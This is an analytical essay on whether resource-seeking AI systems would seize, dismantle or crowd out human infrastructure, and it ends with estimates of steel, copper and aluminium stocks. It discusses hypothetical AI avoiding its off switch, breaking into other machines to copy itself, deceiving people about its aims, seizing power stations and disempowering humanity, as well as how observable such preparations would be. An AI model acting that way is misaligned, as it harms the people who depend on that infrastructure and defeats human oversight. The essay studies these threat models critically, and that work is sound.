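# Would Resource-Hungry AI Systems Target Human Infrastructure, and How Would We Know?

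## What exactly is being claimed, and how can it be tested?

Since the late 2000s, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that a sufficiently capable AI system would gather matter and energy whatever its purpose, and would take them from people unless its designers had given it some reason not to. It could do this without malice. For example, a system whose only task is to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, which require metal, land and electricity. People already occupy much of the land and use the electricity, and over two centuries they have concentrated metal in buildings, power grids, pipes, vehicles and machines. These make up the built environment, and the parts of it that provide shared services, such as the grid and the water mains, are infrastructure.

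From there the argument splits into three claims that are often not kept separate. An expanding AI system might strip a city for its copper and steel. It might take over the city's power stations and keep running them. Or it might have no use for anything in the city but ruin it anyway, by covering the surrounding farmland with solar panels or heating the air. Ore geology and scrap prices bear on whether an AI system would strip a city, but they have very little to do with whether software could get control of a power station.

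### From a chess robot to paperclips

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) asked an audience of AI researchers to picture a robot that plays chess. The talk, given in March 2008, condensed his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, however it was built. Such a robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so avoiding the off switch serves its goal. Breaking into other machines to run copies of itself and stealing resources also serve that goal. Omohundro listed the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and argued that having more of them helps with almost any goal. The goal of winning at chess doesn't take into account harm to whoever had those resources before.

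The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the thesis that certain intermediate aims would help an agent across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include acquiring resources, self-preservation and better technology. Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives", a word Bostrom disliked because it suggests an urge that willpower has to hold back. People fill in tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they care about, not because they have a drive to do it. Similarly, saying that an AI system "wants" copper need only mean that its plans work out better with copper than without it.

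In the best-known sentence on the subject, from a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates people nor loves them, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else." People usually quote the sentence without its context, which is a passage on molecular nanotechnology. This is the hypothetical ability to build things atom by atom with tiny machines that copy themselves. Yudkowsky imagined a fast AI acquiring this ability in about a week and then being able to rearrange all the matter in the solar system. For such a system, a person, a bridge and a boulder are all raw material, and taking them apart requires hardly any effort. Without nanotechnology, people would still be made of atoms that an AI could use, but it would have to take into account the effort of extracting them.

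Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the scenario of "infrastructure profusion". In John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an agent with an innocuous goal turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for serving that goal. "Infrastructure" here means the agent's own equipment, not the roads and grids that people use. The stock example is a system that makes as many paperclips as it can. Bostrom also describes a system that has to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and converts the solar system into "computronium", matter in the best possible arrangement for computing.

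Bostrom argued that even a system asked for only a million paperclips would always have some reason to make a few more, or to build a bigger computer and check, because a system reasoning with probabilities would never be entirely certain that it had reached its target. The 2012 paper had made the same point about a target of thirty-two paperclips, but added that the checking goes on without limit only if it uses up nothing that matters to the system's goal. Danaher admitted that he did not know what to make of this, since it is hard to say what standard of plausibility such possibilities have to meet.

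In its strongest form, the claim about human infrastructure is roughly that almost any goal leaves some use for more matter and energy, and that a very capable system would find that use. The system would also have technology that could easily turn ordinary matter into whatever it needed, and it would place no value on people or on their keeping what they have. Buildings and power grids would be among the things worth taking, because they contain metal that people have already mined and refined.

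An AI system might take metal from cities even though asteroids hold far more of it. In response to a similar objection, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent system can take both the energy of the sun and the energy in living things, provided that each yields more than it takes to extract. Physical evidence can help test whether that condition holds, but Soares did not do the calculation for a bridge or a power line. Bostrom had already put a similar limit on his own thesis, writing that agents may often find it not worth the effort to gather more resources if they lack the technology to acquire them easily or to turn raw matter into useful equipment. He added that the same may hold for agents that have rivals of similar power.

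### Three ways to lose a power station

Seizure in working order means gaining control of infrastructure, by purchase, deceit or force, and keeping it running for one's own ends. A thief who steals a car to drive it does this on a small scale. Because purchase counts, a company that lawfully buys a warehouse and moves in also meets the definition, which will make seizure hard to recognise.

Dismantling means taking infrastructure apart to use its materials. Thieves who cut copper cable from beside a railway line and sell it by weight are dismantling the railway.

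Displacement is the loss of infrastructure, or of its use, because something else takes the land, energy or sunlight people need, or makes the climate intolerable. For example, engineers building a dam may flood a village because they want the valley, even though they have no use for the houses.

Evidence for one of these outcomes may have no bearing on the others, or may even count against them. If an AI system is found to have broken into an electricity company's control network, that is evidence of seizure. It is also weak evidence against dismantling, at least for now, since control of a substation is useless once someone has melted down its transformers. If copper from old buildings turns out to cost more than copper from a mine, the case for dismantling gets weaker, but the electricity company is just as exposed to seizure. A data centre that outbids a town for power displaces the town's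 uses of it without seizing or dismantling anything.

The outcomes can differ even when the result for people is the same. Soares pointed out that an AI which enclosed the sun to collect its light would freeze the Earth without needing anybody's atoms. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying under Soares's post, thought it more likely and more important that the by-products of very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate. He guessed that killing everyone would add between a billionth and a trillionth to the resources an AI could get. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, mostly because of conflict between AI systems or with people. That estimate has little to do with materials, so it doesn't support the idea that AI would mine cities. Soares later told the podcast Clearer Thinking that when AI systems use the world's resources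 for their own ends, people "tend to die as a side effect", which describes displacement better than dismantling.

Nor do the three exclude one another over time. A system could run a steelworks for ten years and scrap it in the eleventh.

### What AI systems run on now

Today's AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in data centres. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so data centres need cooling as well as power. They also need networks to connect the chips to each other and to users. People maintain all of this. The research group AI Impacts points out that the power comes from an external grid, and that people run the power plants and make and install the spare parts. GPUs last about five to seven years, and replacing them depends on one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step has only a few key firms, and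 engineers pass on much of the knowledge through apprenticeship. An AI system without its own robots would therefore fail if it killed these people or destroyed the grid they maintain.

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed a milestone that would mark the end of this dependence, when a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Her January 2026 post called this plausible within five to ten years. A dispute about that timing led to an interview in Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, in which she described the physical requirements, including factories, mines, chip plants and the robots to operate them. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, writing in Scientific American in 2025, listed four things an AI would need in order to cause human extinction: the objective itself, control over the key physical systems, the ability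 to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support.

Until a system reaches that point, its dependence on infrastructure gives it a reason to keep that infrastructure running, whether it seizes it or keeps paying for it. In the online *Resources for Chapter 5* of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the observation that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Even if this is true of people, it applies poorly to a power station, which may be the quickest available source of electricity for years.

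This dependence would not protect all infrastructure, though. A data centre needs some grid and some chip plants, but could do without most of the world's buildings. However, the engineers who keep the chip plants running need houses, food and a way to get to work, so the dependence extends well beyond machines. The AI Impacts post also assumes a system with long-term goals. A system without them would have less reason to preserve its supply chain, but also less reason to accumulate resources. A reader commented that the post overstates the obstacles because its author never tried to solve them from the AI's side. Stockpiling chips, for instance, would let a system run for some years without new ones.

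### The chain of questions

The claim that AI would mine the built environment is true only if several conditions all hold. One is that the system would want more resources. Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 12*, noted that short time horizons, and goals that need few resources, make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable. Another is that the system would take resources from people rather than buy them or go where nobody lives. MIRI's *New paper* describes a formal model in which agents trade only as long as trade gains them more than force would.

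Even if the system would take from people, the built environment still has to be a good source of materials, and judging that requires some terms from mining. The in-use stock of a material is the mass of it in things now in service, which includes copper in the wiring of an occupied house but not copper in a landfill. Ore grade is the share of a rock's mass that is the wanted metal. At a grade of 0.5%, a mine has to dig and crush 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper, even if no copper is lost in processing. Reserves are the deposits that companies can mine profitably today, while resources also include known or expected deposits that they cannot yet mine at a profit. Reserves can grow when prices rise or technology improves, even though the ground holds no more metal, so dividing reserves by yearly use does not give the date when the metal will run out.

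Copper cable is nearly pure metal, so it has a higher concentration of copper than the ore in any mine. But concentration doesn't account for the work of getting the cable out of the walls, or for the people using it. Even if the copper were worth recovering, the cable might be worth more to the AI system intact.

If each of these four steps were 70% likely and independent of the others, the chance of dismantling would be 24%. But the steps are linked. Cheap molecular nanotechnology would make the built stock a good source and working equipment easy to replace, so people can reasonably give the whole chain high or low odds depending on whether they expect that technology. Displacement requires much less. It doesn't depend on the price of scrap, only on growth becoming large enough to crowd people out and on nothing restraining that growth for their sake.

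Whether an AI system would target human infrastructure depends a good deal on timing. A system that still depends on human engineers has reasons to spare the power grid that a system with its own mines and robots lacks. A growing industry may also eventually need more metal than cities contain, and how soon that happens depends on how fast it grows.

The last question is what people could observe in advance. AI Impacts argues that people would find it much easier to notice an AI practising chip manufacture or grid maintenance than to tell whether it was deceiving them about its aims. A forum essay, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, estimates that an independent robot industry would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, and concedes that hiding it could be difficult. Yudkowsky's week-long route to nanotechnology would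 leave almost nothing to observe beforehand. So the version of the claim in which an AI would lose least by dismantling human infrastructure is also the hardest to check in advance. A slower system that has to open mines and order transformers should leave traces in satellite images, power data and metal markets, but ordinary industrial growth leaves many of the same traces.

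## Does a need for resources imply taking them from people?

An agent's need for resources implies that it will take them from people only under further assumptions. A company that needs copper, for example, usually buys it instead of pulling the wiring out of occupied houses. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed one set of these assumptions in a mathematical model, in which an agent divides its resources among the regions of a universe and people live in one of the regions. They proved three theorems about when the agent takes from a region, two for a region it cares nothing about and one for a region it cares about only up to a limit. They describe the proofs as easy, and trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems' conditions are more interesting because they specify what has to be true of an AI system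 and its surroundings before it takes anything.

### A universe divided into regions

The model has a finite number of regions, each with a state at every time step. At each step, the agent divides its pool of resources among the regions and can hold some in reserve. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it has sent there. An action changes the region's state and may use up resources, return them or yield new ones. At the next step, the agent can use its returned, new and reserved resources in any region. It can always do nothing, which uses no resources. "Resources" include energy, matter and technology, since a machine or technique makes new actions possible. The agent may be unable to act in a distant region until it has the means to travel there.

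The agent picks the plan with the highest total score, U = U1(s1) + U2(s2) + … + Un(sn), where si is the final state of region i and Ui(si) is that region's score. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there. If people live in such a region, what the agent does to them doesn't affect that region's score, and its only reason to act there is to get resources to use elsewhere.

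Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if every action in it returns at least the resources that went in, and some action yields new ones. They give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. But their definition requires each action to return what it used within the same step, so a panel that takes a year to return the energy used to make it qualifies only if a step lasts at least a year.

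The first theorem covers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent's best plan leaves idle. In that case, at least one best plan takes from the region. This result is weak because another equally good plan may leave the region alone. Under the second theorem, every best plan takes from the region if the resources gained there let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. The third theorem extends this to an agent that does care about the region. That agent still takes from the region if the improvement elsewhere is larger than the biggest difference that events in the region could make to its score.

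"Taking" here means any action that gets new resources out of the region. Buying electricity at the market price counts, and so does digging up sand that nobody uses. The theorems therefore apply equally to seizure, dismantling, displacement and honest trade, and they can't show which of these an agent would choose.

### Two regions, with numbers

The paper illustrates the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent's score is the number of 1s in the regions it cares about. Burning a bit gives the agent one unit of energy and permanently destroys the bit. Turning a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. The agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it is indifferent to if there are enough 0s elsewhere to use the energy on.

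Burning bits uses no energy in the Bit Universe, so an agent always gains by taking them. It is easy to change the model so that burning does use energy. Suppose the agent's home region has 100 zeros, and people live in a second region with 40 bits. If the agent stays at home, it burns 50 of its own bits and uses the energy to turn the other 50 into 1s, for a score of 50. If it can burn the people's 40 bits without using any energy, it gets 40 units of energy and turns 40 of its zeros into 1s without burning anything at home. It then burns half of the remaining 60 to turn the other half into 1s, for a score of 70.

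Now suppose the agent has to spend 60 units to get those 40 bits, because they are hard to extract or someone is guarding them. If it goes ahead, it burns 60 bits at home to supply those units, gets 40 units back, and spends them on the 40 zeros it has left. Its score is 40, which is worse than staying at home. The best plan leaves the people's region alone, even though the agent is just as indifferent to them as before.

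| Energy spent to take the 40 bits | Net yield | Score if it takes them | Score if it stays at home | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 70 | 50 | Take |
| 10 | 30 | 65 | 50 | Take |
| 40 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Either |
| 60 | −20 | 40 | 50 | Leave |

The score from taking is 50 plus half the net yield, so the decision depends only on whether the net yield is above zero. (In the second row the agent spends energy before it recovers any, so the plan is not strictly a cheap lunch and the second theorem doesn't apply to it. The arithmetic favours taking anyway.)

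The agent can also burn only part of the region. If 10 of the 40 bits were unguarded and each of the other 30 took two units to burn, it would burn the 10 and leave the 30. An indifferent AI system might likewise take everything from a scrapyard and leave a substation alone.

Suppose, in the same example, that the people would trade 25 units of energy for a service that takes the agent 5 units to provide. Trading would then gain the agent 20 units and give it a score of 60, and force would do better only if it used less than 20 units. Waser and Hall had earlier argued that cooperation and trade are themselves useful for nearly any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this only while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. In the example, a more powerful agent would need less energy to take resources by force.

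### What decides the net yield

According to the paper, an agent with no preferences about a region strips it "whenever doing so yields net resources." Anyone who expects such an agent to leave people alone must therefore argue that the resources gained would not justify those spent acquiring them, which the paper considers implausible for the Earth. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day (about 3 kilowatt-hours). The plants and other living matter on an average square metre also hold a one-time store of about 100 million joules of chemical energy (28 kilowatt-hours).

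These figures do not subtract the resources needed for collection, and they cover sunlight and vegetation, not materials such as the steel in a bridge. If anything, they point to displacement, since ten days of sunlight provide as much energy as burning everything that grows on the land. The paper also correctly notes that humans have readily gained a surplus from the Earth's resources, but humans were not taking those resources from an industrial civilisation that wanted to keep them.

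They also dispute Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Their answer, which Soares also gave about the sun and living things, is that an agent can use both the rich source and the poorer one. This is correct in the model, but it relies on the agent having spare capacity. A crew of robots that could recover three tonnes of metal a day from a mine, or one tonne from a city, goes to the mine. The city becomes attractive once there are spare crews. The model also counts only the final state, so a source that becomes worth using after a thousand years is as good as one available today. An agent in a hurry, or one that can't be sure of still existing next year, would start with the best sources and might never reach the poor ones.

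Resistance is harder to fit into the model. Regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources, so the people can destroy whatever the agent sends to their region but can't cut the power to its data centre at home. Present AI systems, however, run on a grid and a supply chain that people operate, so in practice the agent's home region and the people's region are largely the same place. Suppose that taking the 40 bits requires no resources but provokes, with probability p, a response that leaves the agent with a score of zero. Taking them is then worth 70 × (1 − p) on average, which is better than the safe 50 only if p is below about 29%.

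The paper acknowledges several simplifications. The agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on, and other agents appear only as part of an environment whose reactions the agent can predict.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, disputes little in the proofs but much in how people use them. He writes that we already knew an agent with no concern for humanity would treat it badly, just as he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He raises five challenges to theorems of this kind, and the regional model meets all of them.

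He calls one of them premise shifting. The argument for catastrophe requires that agents with a wide variety of goals, including some agents that care about people, pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity. The theorems show instead that an agent will sometimes make a trade-off, moving resources out of the people's region because it values the result elsewhere more. Governments move resources between regions all the time, and often should. A trade-off big enough to disempower everyone would be alarming, but the theorems don't show that one is likely. Moral philosophers have also spent decades on ways to block objectionable trade-offs, such as forbidding some acts whatever they would achieve, or giving more weight to whoever is worst off.

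An AI could presumably consider such ideas too, which leads to what Thorstad calls the wise fool problem. The agent in these arguments is wise enough to overpower humanity, yet its preferences are as simple as counting bits. A related challenge, amorality, is that existing models already reproduce many human moral judgments, so we would need an argument to conclude that a far more capable model would fail to see what is wrong with disempowering people. The usual answer is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. This makes a wise fool possible but doesn't establish that training would produce one. A system could also understand a moral judgment without acting on it.

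Each region's weight in the Bit Universe comes from outside, presumably from whoever built the agent. The challenge of designer neutrality is that the designers could give the people's region a high weight, and the agent would then bring resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly answer this by arguing that an agent that cares about a region still changes it, turning as many bits as it can into 1s and burning the rest, whatever arrangement the residents preferred. Thorstad objects that this relies on human preferences being too complicated for machines to capture, a claim Benson-Tilsen and Soares hardly defend. Their reply still has some force for infrastructure, because an agent might leave a city all its steel but dismantle its railway if it had a different idea of what a good city contains.

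His remaining challenge, threat durability, is that a threat with an easy fix is not much of a threat. He suggests having the agent estimate the probability that humans would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's value by that probability. In the worked example, this stops the agent from taking resources for free whenever the estimate is below 50/70, or about 71%. But the fix gets weaker as taking becomes more valuable. If taking were worth 5,000 instead of 70, the agent would go ahead unless the estimate fell below 1%. His alternative, telling the agent to ignore any act whose estimate is below a fixed threshold, doesn't have this weakness. Both fixes depend on the agent making honest and accurate estimates, and getting it to do so is a large part of what makes alignment difficult.

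### Useful to have is not the same as worth pursuing

An agent that would benefit from more resources may still have no reason to seek them. The philosopher Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help with many of his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failing. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to accumulate resources.

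Gallow then asked what can be predicted about a superintelligent agent if we know nothing about its desires. He gave every possible world a number for how well it satisfies the agent, and drew the numbers independently at random from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. For any two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. When there are more than two options, or a series of choices, the agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. In an illustration with three acts that differ in how much they leave to chance, it picks them 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

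He found no bias towards acquiring resources, and a bias towards a choice doesn't make that choice likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. An agent that prefers to have more choices later also isn't necessarily cautious. If it is offered a safe exit or a round of Russian roulette, and gets the same offer each time it survives, it is more likely to play than to leave, because playing leads to more choices.

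The even odds between any two acts depend heavily on drawing each world's value independently. Real goals tend to give similar worlds similar values. A system that values a world with a million paperclips will almost certainly value the same world with one lamp post moved. This makes anything that helps to reach a whole group of similar worlds more useful, and metal and energy are good candidates. Gallow's result is therefore better evidence of how little we can conclude when we know nothing about an AI's goals than of how an actual AI would behave.

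### Some power, or a catastrophic amount

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often make together: power would help with many goals; many agents would pursue it; and they would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls the second claim Goal Pursuit and the third Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He says that money would help with many of his own goals and that he hopes to be paid every month, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Similarly, an AI system could buy electricity for decades without ever seizing a power station.

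He also asks how badly misaligned a system would have to be. A system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. The argument needs something like "rapid swamping", where achievable gains on the system's other goals are large enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering people. This restates the third theorem of the regional model. If the agent in the worked example put a value of 25 on leaving the people's region intact, it would pass up a gain of 20 points from free taking, but not a gain of 2,000.

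Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they place at least a modest value on the welfare of people in other countries. Large enough gains could swamp a modest value, so the comparison is reassuring only while the possible gains are modest too.

Thorstad tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, for evidence against extreme misalignment. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that AI systems need not take vague instructions too literally, but it is poor evidence of what an agent does when it has real resources to gain. Records of agents at work are more useful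 for that question.

The 2026 paper leaves the regional model to a longer version and concentrates on theorems by Turner and colleagues (2021), which count options. The theorems show that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states of the world, keeping more states within reach is better. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so agents tend to avoid it. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can wander around in forever but never leave. By the same counting, most agents should now go to Dreamland. If they would, the danger is easy to fix. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would notice that all these states are much alike, then counting states was never a good guide to what an agent would do. Likewise, the number of uses for copper is a poor guide to whether an agent would seek it, because most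 of those uses are of no interest to any particular agent.

### The defence, and its limits

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, and defends what he calls an element of truth in the claim that such agents would seek power. He measures power by the range of results an agent can bring about, where a result is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to reach it. Money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's range like this, although Tarsney grants that they would help with every possible end only in a heavily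 idealised picture.

This is compatible with Gallow's billionaire example. Tarsney's result is mainly about which position is better for an agent to be in, and whether the agent tries to reach that position still depends on how much it would have to give up or risk.

He also concedes that real choices are rarely so simple, since most of them close off some possibilities while opening others. No ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals in every case. An example with four possible outcomes illustrates his proof. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that dislikes only one outcome and is equally happy with the rest is certain to get an outcome it likes in the first position,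 but has a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second. The two agents would choose different positions, so which position is more powerful depends on the agent's goals.

Convergence is a better guide when agents could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that this would tempt agents with almost any goals, unless their prospects were already very good or the downsides of seeking such power were very large. He thinks convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing powers, where even the strongest can't hope for anything like that much power and trying to get it is dangerous. Bostrom had put a similar limit on his own thesis.

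Tarsney leaves open whether more power for one agent has to mean less for others. If everyone ordering a pizza would defer to anyone else's choice of toppings, each of them has complete power over the pizza. Copper can't be shared this way, because a tonne of it in a transformer can't also be in a robot. But nobody may be using the copper that is still in the ground, so an agent can acquire resources without taking them from people where there is an unused source.

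Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that giving an agent more possible plans cannot lower the best value it can attain, provided the old plans stay available with the same value and no added penalty. They add that actually acquiring resources may take time, change the environment or provoke responses, and that the calculation should include these effects. In the worked example, being able to take the 40 bits never brings the agent's best score below 50, because it can decline. Actually taking them, with a penalty of 60, lowers the score to 40. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that real behaviour may differ from such results, because an agent may misjudge the consequences of an acquisition, and a trained system may not act on an incentive that exists in a model of it.

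### Which premises survive

Nobody in this debate denies that free resources are at worst useless to an agent that maximises some goal. The reply to Tipler that an agent can use more than one source is also sound, subject to the qualification about time and spare capacity.

The fact that something is useful to an AI system does not imply that the system will pursue it whatever the consequences. Gallow and Thorstad both reject this inference, and Tarsney's defence does not depend on it.

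The regional model assumes indifference to people, and the objections don't show this assumption to be false. Thorstad is right that designers influence what a system values, so treating its goals as a random draw exaggerates our ignorance. How reliably designers can do this is unsettled. Tarsney is unsure how hard alignment will be, but says that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

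The remaining premise is that taking resources from people gains a system more than it uses up. Whether this is true can differ between a copper cable, a steel bridge and a working power station, and much of it can be measured without knowing anything about an AI's goals. If dismantling a bridge uses more resources than the steel is worth to the system, even a system completely indifferent to people has no reason to do it for the steel. It might still demolish the bridge to clear the site.

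## How much material does the built environment hold?

Whether an AI system would gain anything by dismantling cities depends first on how much useful material they contain. Researchers estimate this through material flow analysis, which tracks tonnes of material from extraction through use to waste. Recent estimates imply that the world's built environment holds about 1,400 billion tonnes, most of it concrete and gravel. Metals make up only a few per cent, but that is still a lot compared with known deposits.

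### How to estimate a stock

The method uses a balance equation, which Zibell, Williams and colleagues (2025) write in *Investigating material stocks in Europe* as S(t2) = S(t1) + I − O. The stock at the end of a year is the stock at the start, plus what people put into use during the year, minus what they took out. For example, the International Copper Association's *Stocks and Flows* estimates that products containing 23.15 million tonnes of copper entered use worldwide in 2020 and products containing 13.67 million tonnes left use, so the in-use stock grew by 9.48 million tonnes.

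Researchers get the inflow from production and trade records. Waste statistics are too patchy to give the outflow, so researchers usually estimate it by assuming how long things last. Suppose a town has installed 10 tonnes of copper wiring every year for 60 years. If wiring lasts exactly 30 years, the town now has 300 tonnes in use and each year discards the 10 tonnes it installed 30 years before. If wiring lasts 50 years, the town has 500 tonnes in use. Real wiring doesn't all fail at the same age, so researchers use a curve that gives the share of each year's wiring still in service after each number of years. The curve is especially uncertain for buildings, because nobody can know the average lifetime of a generation of buildings while many of them are still standing.

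This is the top-down method. The bottom-up method is to count objects and multiply by the material in each. If the same town has 3,000 homes with 100 kilograms of copper wiring each, they hold 300 tonnes, which would be consistent with a lifetime of 30 years. But this leaves out the shops and the cables under the street unless somebody counts those too. A top-down estimate includes their copper because it appears in production records, but it can't show where in the town the copper is. Bottom-up studies increasingly count from maps and satellite images, as Haberl, Baumgart and colleagues (2025) did for the world's buildings in *Weighing the global built environment*.

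The two routes give different global totals. For her master's thesis at McGill University, *Global end-use inventory of the anthropogenic mass*, Matitia (2022) counted 23 classes of structures and objects, from roads and houses to tractors and military equipment. They added up to 66% of the top-down total, with an uncertainty of 33 percentage points either way. Part of the shortfall may be items missing from her list. For six of the nine materials she examined, the two routes agreed within the margin of error.

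### The world total

The most familiar estimate, from Elhacham and colleagues (2020), is that human-made mass was about 1,100 billion tonnes in 2020, roughly equal to the dry mass of all living things. Matitia explains that they extended to 2020 a series that Krausmann and colleagues had compiled for 1900 to 2015. *From extraction to end-uses and waste management* (Wiedenhofer, Streeck and colleagues, 2024) used a more detailed top-down model of 177 countries and found that the stock had already reached 1,093 billion tonnes in 2016. The European Environment Agency puts the European Union's stock at 154 billion tonnes in 2022, or 11% of the world's, which implies a world total of about 1,400 billion tonnes.

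Growth explains most of the difference between these figures. The stock in Wiedenhofer's model grew by 20% between 2011 and 2016, or about 3.7% a year, and six more years at that rate would bring it to about 1,360 billion tonnes. *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes*, a study of built structures in the United States, reports that the world's stock has doubled roughly every 20 years. The figure of 1,100 billion for 2020 is therefore probably too low. The totals are not independent, though, because Krausmann is one of Wiedenhofer's co-authors and the technical report behind the Agency's figure uses Wiedenhofer's model. An error in the shared data or assumptions could affect all of them.

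Of the 1,093 billion tonnes in 2016, roads held 313 billion, homes 290 billion, other civil engineering (such as dams, bridges, railways and pipes) 243 billion, and non-residential buildings 234 billion. Machinery, vehicles and all other products made up the remaining 13 billion tonnes, or 1.2%.

The best breakdown by material is for the EU, where construction materials make up 93% of the stock, iron and steel 4%, wood 2%, and everything else 1%. An earlier estimate for 2016 splits up the construction materials, with concrete at 49% of the total, loose sand and gravel at 34%, asphalt at 7% and bricks at 4%. The shares may differ elsewhere, but concrete, gravel and asphalt also dominate the world total. An AI system would be unlikely to dismantle a city for these materials, since sand, gravel and limestone are available in the ground in most parts of the world. It would presumably do so for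 the metals, if at all.

The EU's computers and precision instruments, which an AI system might want most, weighed about 4 million tonnes in 2016, less than 0.003% of the stock. Most of their value comes from how they are made.

The stock is also very unevenly distributed, with a tenfold difference per person between rich and poor countries in Wiedenhofer's model. Streeck, Veléz-Henao and colleagues (2025), in *Small increases in material stocks to achieve decent living standards globally*, estimate that a person needs on average about 38 tonnes of buildings, infrastructure and equipment for a decent life, not counting the sand and gravel in roads and civil engineering. In thirty countries of sub-Saharan Africa, people have less than 40% of what they need. An AI system looking for metal would find far more of it per person in Europe or North America, where people, unlike those in the poorer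 countries, could lose some of it before falling below that minimum.

### Steel, aluminium and copper

*World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026), from the industry's trade association, worldsteel, provides production figures for a rough top-down estimate of steel. World output rose from 189 million tonnes in 1950 to about 1.9 billion in 2024. Interpolating linearly between the years listed gives a total of about 66 billion tonnes for the period. Some of that steel has since been scrapped, and some never reached a product, because factories cut parts out of sheets and send the offcuts back to be melted.

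| Assumed lifetime of steel | Output over that many years to 2024 | In use, if a fifth is lost in manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 41 billion tonnes | 33 billion tonnes |
| 40 years | 49 billion tonnes | 39 billion tonnes |
| 50 years | 56 billion tonnes | 45 billion tonnes |

Raising the lifetime from 30 to 50 years adds only about a third to the stock, compared with two-thirds in the town example, because steel output has grown so much that most of the steel in use is fairly new under any of these assumptions. If only a tenth is lost in manufacture, the range becomes 37 to 50 billion tonnes. A reasonable middle figure is about 40 billion tonnes, or 5 tonnes per person worldwide. The EU has about 14 tonnes per person, within the range of 6 to 16 tonnes of iron that *Steel all over the world* found for the richer countries of the OECD. Growth from 40 billion tonnes would also fit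 a forecast of 71 billion tonnes in use by 2050, published by AIST (2025), an association of steel engineers.

Most of this steel is probably in structures. In the EU, vehicles, machines, furniture, appliances and other movable goods together weighed about 2 billion tonnes in 2016, while the stock of iron and steel weighed nearly 6 billion. Even if the movable goods had been solid steel, more than three-fifths of the metal would be elsewhere. Roads contain hardly any, which leaves buildings and other civil engineering, which hold it as beams, rails, pipes and the reinforcing bars inside concrete.

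The aluminium industry is much younger. According to the International Aluminium Institute's *75% of all aluminium ever produced is still in use today*, smelters made 1.6 billion tonnes of aluminium from ore between 1888 and 2021, of which 1.2 billion tonnes remained in use. More than 70% of all production has happened since 2000, so most aluminium products have not had time to wear out. Recycling Today (2010) put the stock at about 640 million tonnes, split equally between buildings (mainly windows, roofs and cladding), transport, and overhead cables and machinery together. The stock has nearly doubled since then, and the split may have changed.

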